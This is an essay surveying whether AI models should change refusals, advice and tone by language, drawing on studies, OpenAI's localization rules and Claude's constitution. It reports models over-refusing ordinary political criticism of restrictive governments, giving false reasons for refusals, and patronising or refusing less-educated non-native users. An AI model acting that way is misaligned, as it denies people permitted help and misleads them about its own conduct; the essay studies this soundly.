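The text available in a language reflects what its speakers think, but also what their governments let them publish. A model that learns local norms from that text may also learn the censors' norms. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) describes a study of this problem published in *Nature* in May 2026. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. The English answer was that China is not generally considered one, while the Chinese answer was that it depends on how one defines democracy. They found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Reshef Kera wants to preserve the differences that appear in lightly tuned models, but some of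 those differences may come from government propaganda. DeepSeek's attempts to talk a Chinese-speaking user out of a protest may have a similar origin.

A larger study found a related problem that was not caused by the language of the conversation. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 it sent ten models from six companies requests about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeating each request five times. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not.

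When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. But when it asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence.

Every prompt was in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the gap depended on which country the user wanted to criticise. The study did not test whether the same models would refuse more often in Thai or Chinese. Speech laws do not fully explain the pattern, since Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The gap also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones, compared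 with 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% and 24% for GPT-5.2. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training text, later training or deliberate restrictions.

The reasons the models gave were unreliable too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president. It wrote in one refusal that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. When asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited the country's lèse-majesté laws against insulting the monarchy, which are no reason to refuse an Australian who wants to protest in Brisbane.

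This is a serious problem for the strong claim. If local norms set the threshold for refusing political requests, people who live under a repressive government lose help with criticising it, and foreigners may lose that help too. Tying the threshold to language could be worse, because the restriction would also apply to Thai speakers in exile.

Someone who favours adaptation can answer that a model should follow what speakers believe, not what their rulers permit. But in a country where criticism can lead to prison, people may not tell a survey or a community panel what they believe, and the government may choose who sits on the panel. Lucas and colleagues recognise this danger, citing a finding that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove speech their governments dislike. For political speech, a standard from outside the country is safer, such as international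 human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses and which strongly protects criticism of governments. A model that followed it could still adapt to a user in Bangkok by writing the flyer in idiomatic Thai and warning the user that handing it out could lead to prison.

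## The case for a fixed decision with locally suited wording

A developer can accept both that safeguards should be equally strong in every language and that a refusal worded for English speakers may be rude in Japanese, because a model can change how it words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. The middle position is that the model should make the same decision about whether to help and give the same facts in every language, but adapt its tone, its formality and how much it softens its wording to local custom.

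A model following this rule would refuse to find the classmate's address whether the user asked in English or Japanese. In English, it might refuse in one sentence and offer to draft a message to the alumni association. In Japanese, it might apologise first, use polite verb endings and explain the same offer at greater length.

The reason a model gives for refusing is harder to classify as part of the decision or part of the wording. It is a factual claim about why the model declined, so a model that is protecting the classmate would be lying to the Japanese user if it gave a lack of access to address records as its reason. Customs differ over which excuses are tactful, but anyone who wants the facts to stay fixed has to fix the reason too, and can vary only how gently the model puts it.

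Under this position, users can't get past a refusal by switching languages, and auditors can check whether the model's decisions match across languages. But the hardest objection to identical behaviour still applies, because somebody has to choose the decision used everywhere, and that choice may reflect English-speaking norms however courteously it is worded in Urdu.

### OpenAI's localization policy

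OpenAI has adopted much of this position. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how it adapts its models for countries that want AI suited to local needs but cannot build a leading model themselves. One pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

Some of the commitments are red lines that apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI arranges with governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate people or erode civic participation, and it promises to protect users' privacy. A government could not, for example, order a localized model that helps its police track dissidents.

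For its consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also commits to a limit on localization, which may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The word "balance" matters because an answer about a border dispute could contain ten true sentences and still mislead if nine of them set out one country's claim.

Local law may still force OpenAI to leave something out. OpenAI promises to tell the user, in each affected response, what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself, and to identify anything it has added. Suppose Thai law required OpenAI to remove criticism of the king from an answer. The substance of the answer would change, but the user would know that criticism of the monarchy was left out because of the law, and could look for it elsewhere.

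The policy leaves several matters open, including how far advice may differ between languages. Its rule on substance covers facts, but advice involves more than facts, and OpenAI also wants localized models to reflect "cultural norms and values". The rule would allow a model to give an eldest child deciding whether to leave ageing parents for a career abroad the same facts in Korean and English but opposite recommendations.

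OpenAI also localizes by country and does not say what should happen when people in one country use different languages. Estonia, for example, has a large Russian-speaking minority. A student there who writes in Russian might get the Estonian version's manner, one suited to Russian speakers, or whatever the model happens to have learned.

Finally, the promise of disclosure covers only changes that OpenAI knows about, and OpenAI may not notice an omission that comes from the training text. Researchers found that ChatGPT was more evasive in Chinese than in English about whether China is a democracy, and they traced the difference to the training text.

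### How the Model Spec separates manner from substance

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root instruction in a conversation. Even a hint from the context can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. The Model Spec also says that localization should never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law.

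The effect of that clause depends on which instructions are guidelines. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that instructions on tone and style are guidelines. Those on truthfulness and objectivity rank one level higher, and only an explicit request can override them, because a model's account of the facts should not "quietly drift based on vibes". This order of precedence amounts to the middle position, since a message in formal Korean can make the model more formal but should not change what it tells the user about a border dispute.

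The clause applies to OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their members to follow the same principles. A firm that sells a Turkish-language assistant built on GPT could let it present local politics differently, as long as it kept to the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions, so it is unclear whether the stricter commitments cover it.

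According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company replaced the Spec's earlier refusal style with "safe completion", in which a model gives as much help as it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make answers near safety limits more helpful and transparent. But safe completion also makes a fixed decision harder to define. If a model either helps or declines, an auditor can easily compare the outcomes in two languages. A model that can help in part might name the classmate's town when asked in English but only suggest an alumni office when asked in Japanese, so the developer has to specify how much help it should give.

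OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a reorganisation around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide and act for themselves, and showing care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms. At the same time, OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style.

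In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and found the red-line principles unchanged, so the clause on localization survives. The stated purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable laws. The emphasis on privacy suggests that a refusal to reveal the classmate's address should hold in any language. The emphasis on applicable laws allows decisions to vary by jurisdiction rather than by language, so a user in Berlin would get the same decision in German and in Turkish.

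With most of the style rules gone, the wording of a refusal depends more on the model's judgment of which social norms apply. A Moroccan student in Lyon who writes in Arabic could reasonably expect Moroccan manners, French ones or those of an international university. OpenAI's summary of the changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions new guidance on context, memory and personalization but none on language. Examples could settle such cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so do not teach the model how to handle hard cases.

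### What Claude's constitution asks for

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, and thinks the October update widened the gap. The constitution doesn't rank tone below truthfulness, so its guidance on localization has to come from its passages on pluralism and honesty.

Anthropic wants people of many traditions, religions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude. It wants Claude to help people on their own terms and be wary of flattening the world's diversity, though this does not mean being bland or pleasing everyone. Someone could cite the warning about flattening to argue for adapting behaviour to each language, or could argue for identical behaviour on the grounds that a model welcome to everyone must treat everyone alike.

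The passages on honesty are closer to the middle position. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It may choose what to emphasise and frame hard news with compassion, but it may not mislead or tell even white lies. It should be open about declining a request, though it need not always explain why. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness, so a Japanese refusal that only calls the request "difficult" could be a problem. A native speaker may find that wording perfectly clear, however, and the constitution does not specify whose understanding determines whether a statement is vague.

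Anthropic has since measured how the values Claude expresses vary with language, and in July 2026 it acknowledged that the constitution does not specify how they should vary. The honesty standard presumably applies in every language, because Anthropic makes no exceptions. But that standard gives little guidance on how formal or apologetic Claude should be in Korean, or on whether its advice about family duties may differ by language.

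### Dividing by subject

Another version of the middle position distinguishes between subjects. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, argue that a model is robust if it gives the same answer in every language to a question whose answer can be checked, such as the boiling point of water. Where judgments depend on a society's culture, they argue, identical answers may be a distortion. One might expect a model working in Hindi, for example, to draw on the values in what Hindi speakers have written.

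To test whether models do this, Vicario and colleagues took 13 questions that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study word identically. Each asks how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They put each question to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten times in each language that interviewers had used in a country, and averaged the scores. For countries with several languages, they weighted each language's average by its share of the survey questionnaires, so the Swiss score is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. They then compared the scores with what people in each country had answered.

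The model's answers varied considerably with language, but languages from the same family did not reliably produce similar answers. Its scores matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Overall, the model made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are, though this varied by subject.

| Subject | Actions | The model's scores compared with people's answers |
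|---|---|---|
| Civic duties | Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, taking bribes | Stricter than people, and near "never justifiable" almost everywhere |
| Personal life and bioethics | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much less varied between countries, and close to the Western range |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people in non-Western countries, mixed in Western ones |
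| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting than people, and more varied between countries |

The paper contradicts itself on personal life and bioethics. It describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-Western countries, but elsewhere it says that the scores moved towards those of Western countries, where people are more accepting. The second account is more plausible, since a model that scores close to Western countries would be more permissive than people in most other countries.

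These results give little reason to expect that a model will adapt by itself where adaptation is appropriate. People in different countries disagree widely about abortion and homosexuality, yet the model's answers on those subjects hardly varied between languages. They varied most on political violence, which people nearly everywhere reject. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the model treats the phrase as milder or more severe depending on the language and context. If so, the variation has little to do with culture. The study tested one small, ageing model and asked it only for numbers, so newer models giving full advice may behave differently. But a developer who wants answers to vary between languages on some subjects and not others should not assume that the model will vary the right ones.

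Sorting the subjects is also difficult. English and Japanese speakers give different answers when asked whether someone who has only read about skiing knows how to ski, because their concepts differ, even though the question seems to have a checkable answer. Whether a husband's violence is his wife's fault is a moral question, yet few people who want models to respect culture would let the answer vary. A specification that divided questions by subject would need a list of which answers may vary, and people would argue about that list much as they now argue about the answers.

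Claude's constitution also distinguishes between subjects, but draws a different conclusion. When the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say plainly what it shows, even if the answer is unwelcome. When informed people disagree because their values differ, as on abortion, Claude should by default present the main views fairly and not offer its own. If Claude does this in every language, it doesn't have to choose between a Western answer and a local one. This approach helps someone who wants to understand a controversy more than it helps the eldest child, who has to decide whether to take the job.

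### Can wording change without changing the message?

The middle position assumes that a model can change its wording without changing what the reader learns. The English and Japanese answers need not be translations of each other, but their readers should reach the same beliefs about whether the model will help, why it refuses if it does, what the facts are and how certain they are. To check this, a developer has to ask readers of both languages what they understood. Translating the Japanese answer back into English is not enough, because the translation may keep the literal meaning but lose what a Japanese reader would infer.

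It is not always clear what counts as wording. Mowshowitz found that the material OpenAI removed in October as style guidance included sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. Mowshowitz reasonably objects that loving humanity "is not a 'style'". A model that cares less about the person asking may miss some of what that person needs, and so give different help as well as sound colder.

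The assumption may not hold for softened refusals, hedges and praise. A user who receives an apology, an excuse and an offer of other help may not realise that the model has refused, and may keep waiting for the address. A hedge that is customary in one language can sound like real uncertainty in another, so one patient may take a warning about mixing two medicines seriously while another ignores it. Praise can make the model's assessment seem more favourable than it is. If a model follows a local custom of complimenting a manuscript warmly before criticising it, the writer may remember the compliments and send it to a publisher unrevised.

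## The case for adapting to the person instead of the language

Writers in two countries that share a language may differ on whether they expect praise before criticism, and any of them may prefer to hear the criticism straight away. People who hold the fourth position therefore want a model not to infer customs from language. They think it should behave the same way in every language and adapt only to what it knows about the user and the setting, such as the user's country, their expertise or a request for blunt answers. A request for the classmate's address would get the same refusal in Japanese as in English, as far as grammar permits. A user who had asked for formality would get a formal refusal in either language.

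Knowing about the individual user can make a large difference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that experts want technical depth while beginners want links to ideas they already know, so an explanation that suits one user can be confusing or patronising to another.

### One language, many norms

A medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) uses this example to show that people who share a language can differ in their clinical norms, resources and beliefs about health. They can also live under different laws. A question in Arabic about where to buy wine is ordinary in Beirut, but selling wine is a crime in Kuwait.

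English is no better a guide to a person's values. Based on survey answers, Nigeria scores 1.94 on Jeripity Venkata's five-point scale of individualism, Germany 3.38 and the United States 3.52. Germany is much closer to the United States than English-speaking Nigeria is.

Language carries some information about culture. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. To decide who belonged to each culture, it combined nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, primary language, family background and self-described identity, on the grounds that no single one was enough. A model that goes by language alone has at most one of these seven clues, since people often write to a model in a language other than their primary one.

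In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba to hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Nearly four in five people in Curaçao speak mainly Papiamentu at home, yet English dominated both conversations. The creole and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of those about local food and culture. Students rarely mixed languages within a message but did switch between messages. A model that adapted to language would have changed its manner from one message to the next while talking to the same student.

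Researchers use language as a stand-in for culture anyway, largely because it is always available. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture in language technology, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main stand-in, and 22.2% used a country or region. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found a similar link in models, whose answers tended to draw on the culture associated with the language of the question. The researchers translated the answers into English and had another model judge which culture each one reflected.

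But the same change of language can shift different models' advice in opposite directions. Jeripity Venkata also posed the dilemmas with the user's country stated, once in English and once in the country's own language. Using the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist, and it had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's. These shifts are small, but a Hindi speaker who has already said where they live gains nothing from an adjustment whose direction depends on which company's model they use.

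### A copyright question in Cantonese

Where a user lives can also determine whether a request is harmful. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), run by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran into this problem with Cantonese, which is spoken in southern China, Southeast Asia, North America and elsewhere. Canada's team translated the test prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to get models to violate copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the poem's copyright in Canada expired on 1 January 2016, so the request was harmless there and refusing it would have been over-refusal.

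The language of the prompt could not have determined the answer. Hong Kong also protects a work for 50 years after its author's death, so moving from Hong Kong to Canada would not have changed the answer. But in Britain the term is 70 years, and the poem stays in copyright until the end of 2035. Two sisters from Hong Kong, one living in Toronto and one in Manchester, should get different answers even if they write identical Cantonese. A model can give each the right answer only if it has each sister's location.

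The Canadian team concluded that anyone testing a model in Cantonese has to choose an audience in advance. It saw a similar difficulty in Farsi. The prompts were in formal Farsi, but people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Even a test aimed at one country may therefore not show how a model treats its ordinary users.

### Keeping the person fixed while the language changes

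If a model adapts to the person, its answers should stay the same when that person changes language. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) tested whether they do in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. Their example is a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as which sport is most popular, where each option is a typical answer from a particular country. They removed every mention of a country from the questions and prepared versions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. They then gave the model a fixed background, such as "You are a person from Mexico", and asked each question in all eight languages. That instruction gives the model a nationality instead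 of describing the user, so the test only approximates what a Mexican user would experience.

To score consistency, they adapted Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between several raters, by treating each language as a rater:

κ_S = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of language pairs in which the model gave the same answer. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model chose each option overall. An invalid answer counts as matching nothing, so a model cannot improve its score by producing nonsense. Suppose a model chooses each of four options equally often overall, and on every question it gives one answer in six languages and another in the other two. Of the 28 language pairs, 15 + 1 = 16 agree, so P_o is 0.57, P_e is 0.25, and the score is 0.43.

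A model can score perfectly on consistency without following the stated background, for example by giving a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight languages. Another model might follow the background only in Spanish. Resck and colleagues therefore separately measured how often the answers matched the stated country.

Their remedy trains a model towards its own most common answer, so nobody has to decide which answer is correct. The model first answers each question in all eight languages with no background stated. If it chooses one option in more languages than any other, and in at least two, that option becomes the preferred answer in all eight. For each language, the researchers then pair the preferred answer with a rejected one, which is the model's original answer if it was different, or another option picked at random if it was the same. They leave out some questions so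 that the training does not keep correcting the same few languages. Finally, they apply direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, to all eight versions of a question together.

The table shows the results before and after training. Where the researchers stated a background, the figures are averages over eight nationalities.

| Model | Consistency, no background stated | Consistency, background stated | Answers matching the stated country |
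|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.324 → 0.409 | 42.4% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.424 → 0.473 | 49.9% → 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 0.618 → 0.664 | 58.4% → 55.9% |

Stating a background alone raised the consistency score only slightly, by at most 0.04. Training raised it more but did not make the models better at following the background. Llama's answers matched the stated country less often after training, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded the most common answer and never mentioned a background. A softer version of the consensus rule recovered most of that loss. All three models are fairly small and date from 2024, so current leading models may follow a stated background much better.

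Resck and colleagues recommend this training only where a stated background makes clear which culture applies. When the user has given no background, they think adapting to the language is often appropriate, so they don't go as far as the fourth position. They also warn that a developer could use the same method to impose one culture's answers on everyone.

Naming a culture can also distort advice. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models 600 questions about personal relationships. They compared the advice a model gave in another language with its advice in English when playing a native speaker of that language. One question was about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it played a Korean speaker in English, it suggested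 demanding that he take responsibility. Across the study, playing a native speaker made models more likely to recommend confrontation. Won and Hu did not ask native speakers which advice they preferred, so the study can't show which version is more authentic.

### Worse treatment for some users

The most serious objection to adapting to the person is that models have treated some people worse after learning about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B by placing short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less-educated users and for non-native English speakers.

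Claude also refused to answer less-educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. In one, Claude declined because the terminology seemed beyond the user's experience of life "in your small village". Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users.

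These refusal figures come from one old model, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures. The later studies below test newer models on related questions, but they do not repeat the comparison by education and fluency.

- *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) measured refusals of harmless tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% with no biography, 38.1% with a generic one and 46.0% with one that disclosed a mental health condition. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 11.4% to 13.1% and then 15.9%.
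- *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined biographies with political questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. The older Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative users 1.6 times as often as liberal ones. But it refused politically neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so it may have been lenient towards liberals more than suspicious of conservatives.
- *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused ordinary requests from any of eight identity groups, including immigrants. The amount of hedging still varied with the user's identity.

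Second-language writers can also get worse answers even when they say nothing about themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open-weight models. Less fluent requests got lower-quality answers. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did copy weak vocabulary and organisation. The study did not measure refusals.

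### Asking instead of guessing

Supporters of the fourth position can reply that a model should act on what users say instead of guessing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models infer users' traits from stereotypes and sometimes assume a gender other than the one the user has stated. It recommends that a model keep a neutral picture of users who have said nothing about themselves.

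But the biographies in the MIT study stated the users' education and fluency, so telling a model who the user is does not guarantee better treatment. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identities with identities the model could infer from dialect. In the two small models they tested, saying that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English reduced them to almost zero. The dialect prompts also produced more negative content on sensitive subjects, so fewer refusals did not simply mean better treatment.

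The case for adapting to the person is stronger if the model adapts to preferences rather than identities. A user who writes "Explain this without jargon" has told the model what to do. If the user writes only "I left school at 14", the model has to guess what they can understand, and it has to guess even more from a nationality. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries to choose between following a local norm and allowing a personal preference. Participants agreed with one another least when judging situations in their own culture.

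Borah and colleagues found that models let stated preferences override norms more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Unless developers train against that difference, a user's stated wishes could count for less in India than in Canada.

A user's preference cannot settle every question. A dinner guest in India may want to start while the food is hot, but would probably like to know that the hosts expect everyone to wait. The model can mention the custom and leave the choice to the guest. It needs to be more cautious about claims that would unlock restricted help, since anyone looking for a classmate's address can pretend to be a police officer. A request for a gentler or blunter refusal carries little of that risk because it does not change what help the user gets.

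When the answer depends on a fact about the user, the model can ask for it. For the copyright in Eliot's poem, it can ask which country they are in. But it can't ask about everything. In its first reply in Japanese, it has to choose a verb ending, and the language may be its only clue about the user. Guessing at first is compatible with the fourth position if the user can correct the guess.

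## How differently people refuse in different languages

A developer who wants a model's wording to follow local custom, even if only as a first guess about a new user, needs to know how speakers of each language refuse. Linguists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with questionnaires. They have found some real differences between languages, but several of the best-known ones, including Japanese indirectness, shrink or reverse when researchers change the situation or the method.

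### Breaking a refusal into parts

Much of this research uses a scheme that Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published in 1990 in *Pragmatic Transfer in ESL Refusals*. Sadler and Eröz's *I Refuse You!* reproduces the scheme and its questionnaire. The scheme divides a refusal into short units called semantic formulas, which are of three kinds. Direct refusals include "No", "I can't" and the rare "I refuse". Indirect strategies imply the refusal, such as by making an excuse ("I have a headache"), apologising, suggesting an alternative, promising to help next time, citing a principle or changing the subject. Adjuncts, such as "I'd love to" or "thanks", accompany a refusal but don't express one on their own, and "I'd love to" by itself would be an acceptance.

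The questionnaire is a discourse completion task, which describes a situation and asks people to write what they would say. In one of its 12 situations, a boss asks an employee to stay an extra hour or two. A blank follows for the employee's answer, and then the boss says that's too bad, because they were hoping the employee could stay. Only a refusal fits the blank, so the instructions don't have to mention refusing. The situations cover requests, invitations, offers and suggestions, and each type comes once from someone of higher rank than the participant, once from an equal and once from someone of lower rank.

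To score an answer, researchers label its formulas in order. Suppose someone writes, "I'd love to help, but I'm sorry, I can't stay. I have to collect my daughter." The labels are positive opinion, regret, direct refusal and excuse. The researchers then compare how often and in what order each group uses the formulas. They also compare the content, since "I'm busy" and "I have three final exams tomorrow" are both excuses but the second is harder to argue with. Takahashi and Beebe, in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, generally counted a formula as part of a group's typical order only if at least 40% of the group used it.

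The boss's reply in this task forces people to refuse, so it measures how they refuse, not whether they would have chosen to. The results can therefore guide a model's wording, but they cannot justify letting its decision whether to help vary by language.

### Japanese and American refusals

The 1990 study compared 20 Japanese people answering in Japanese, 20 answering in English and 20 Americans. When Americans refused an equal, they typically began with a positive opinion, then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. Japanese participants usually began with an apology or regret and went straight to the excuse. They also apologised more often to people above them than to people below them. *Refusals Realizations in Three Different Cultures* (Al-Kahtani, 2005) reports that the Americans in the 1990 study paid more attention to familiarity. They were brief with superiors and subordinates and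 gave friends and acquaintances more detail. Japanese excuses tended to be vaguer. For example, one participant turned down a salesman's dinner invitation with "I have to go to Europe soon."

Takahashi and Beebe also counted the formulas in a study of 80 people, including 20 Japanese who answered in Japanese and 20 Americans. The table shows the average number of times a person in each of those two groups used a formula across the 12 refusals.

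| Formula | Japanese, in Japanese | Americans, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Regret or apology | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Avoidance, such as hesitating or changing the subject | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Dissuasion, such as criticising the request or telling the other person not to worry | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Positive opinion | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Gratitude | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The Americans refused directly about twice as often as the Japanese, but still only about four times in 12. Both groups relied mainly on excuses and used them almost equally often.

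The study's other 40 participants were Japanese speakers writing in English, and many of them kept Japanese habits. When an employee asked for a raise, none of the Americans began their answer by sympathising with the employee's situation, but some people in every group of Japanese learners did. Fluent learners sometimes sounded more Japanese than beginners, because they had enough English to say that a party invitation had left them "delighted and honored". A model that adopted American manners whenever someone wrote in English would misjudge some of these learners.

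The effect of rank is hard to isolate in these studies because each combination of rank and type of refusal appears only once in the questionnaire. The only request from a subordinate is for a raise, and the only one from a superior is to stay late, so a difference between the answers may be due to the money or the hour rather than rank. The categories also suit English better than Japanese, which distinguishes an apology from an expression of regret. The English "I'm sorry" can be either, and the counts above combine them. Sadler and Eröz reviewed the small number of studies on refusals and noted that nobody seemed to have replicated any of them.

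Yasui's later and larger study, *Indirectness in Request Refusals* (2005), allows a partial check of these findings. Yasui asked 125 American and 94 Japanese students what they would say if a boss or a co-worker wanted help with a computer problem. The Japanese students were again more likely to begin with an apology. Fifty-one did so, compared with 15 of the Americans, who most often began with an excuse. The Japanese students also used more formulas per answer, an average of 3.2 compared with 2.6. But they were no less likely to say outright that they couldn't help, with 15 doing so compared with 14 of the larger American group.

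Rank had the opposite effect from what the 1990 study would suggest. Both groups used more formulas with the co-worker than with the boss, and apologised to the co-worker more. But all 45 Japanese students who answered the boss used honorific forms, compared with only six of the 49 who answered the co-worker. Perhaps the honorifics had already shown the boss enough respect that further apologies seemed unnecessary, though this would not explain why the Americans also apologised to the boss less.

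Yasui's participants could also agree to help, and the Americans were more inclined to. On a scale from 1 (refusing) to 7 (complying), the Americans rated their own answers 4.1 on average, while the Japanese students rated theirs 2.8. People who think the Japanese can't say no would have predicted the reverse. The difference also makes it harder to compare the two groups' wording, because someone who offers to take a quick look at the computer has less to apologise for than someone who refuses altogether.

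Which group was gentler depended on how the scores were combined. Yasui ranked the formulas from 1, for an insult, to 12, for complete acceptance, and averaged the ranks in each answer. By that measure, the Americans were gentler. Yasui considered this counterintuitive and added the ranks together instead, which made the Japanese answers look gentler, though not significantly so. Adding favours longer answers, so choosing a method means deciding whether three mildly softened phrases are gentler than one very soft one. An auditor who scored a model's refusals for politeness would face the same choice.

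Interviews can show what people think of each other's refusals, which counting formulas cannot. Ebsworth and Kodama (2011), in *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, had eight pairs of Japanese women and eight pairs of American women act out a request and its refusal, then interviewed them. The Americans often proposed another plan and spoke about the importance of honesty. The Japanese women often implied their refusal by postponing the matter. Japanese informants found some of the American refusals impolite, while Americans saw the postponing as a problem. The study is small, but it gives the best reason in this literature for adapting wording at all, because each group objected to a way of refusing that seemed ordinary to the other.

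### Italian, German, Chinese and Arabic comparisons

Italian and American students soften refusals differently. In *The Pragmatics of Refusing a Request in Italian and American English*, Verzella and Tommaso (2020) had student helpers approach 50 students at a university in North Dakota and 50 at one in southern Italy, and ask each to join a conversation group for international students that would meet three times a week for two hours. Nobody refused bluntly. The Americans praised the idea more often (60%, compared with 26% of the Italians), while the Italians gave an explanation more often (70%, compared with 48% of the Americans). One Italian student explained that she was about to graduate and didn't know what she would do afterwards.

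These were spoken answers to requests the students believed were real, so they are better evidence than questionnaires. But they came from one request on two campuses. When asked for help with a computer, Yasui's American students mostly began with an excuse instead of praise, so there may be no typical American refusal for a model to imitate.

Refusal styles also differ within Europe. Verzella and Tommaso cite a 2015 study by Siebold and Busch in which German speakers tended to express appreciation, as the Americans in North Dakota did, while Spanish speakers preferred indirect refusals with explanations and postponement. A developer who grouped languages into Western and Eastern would miss this difference.

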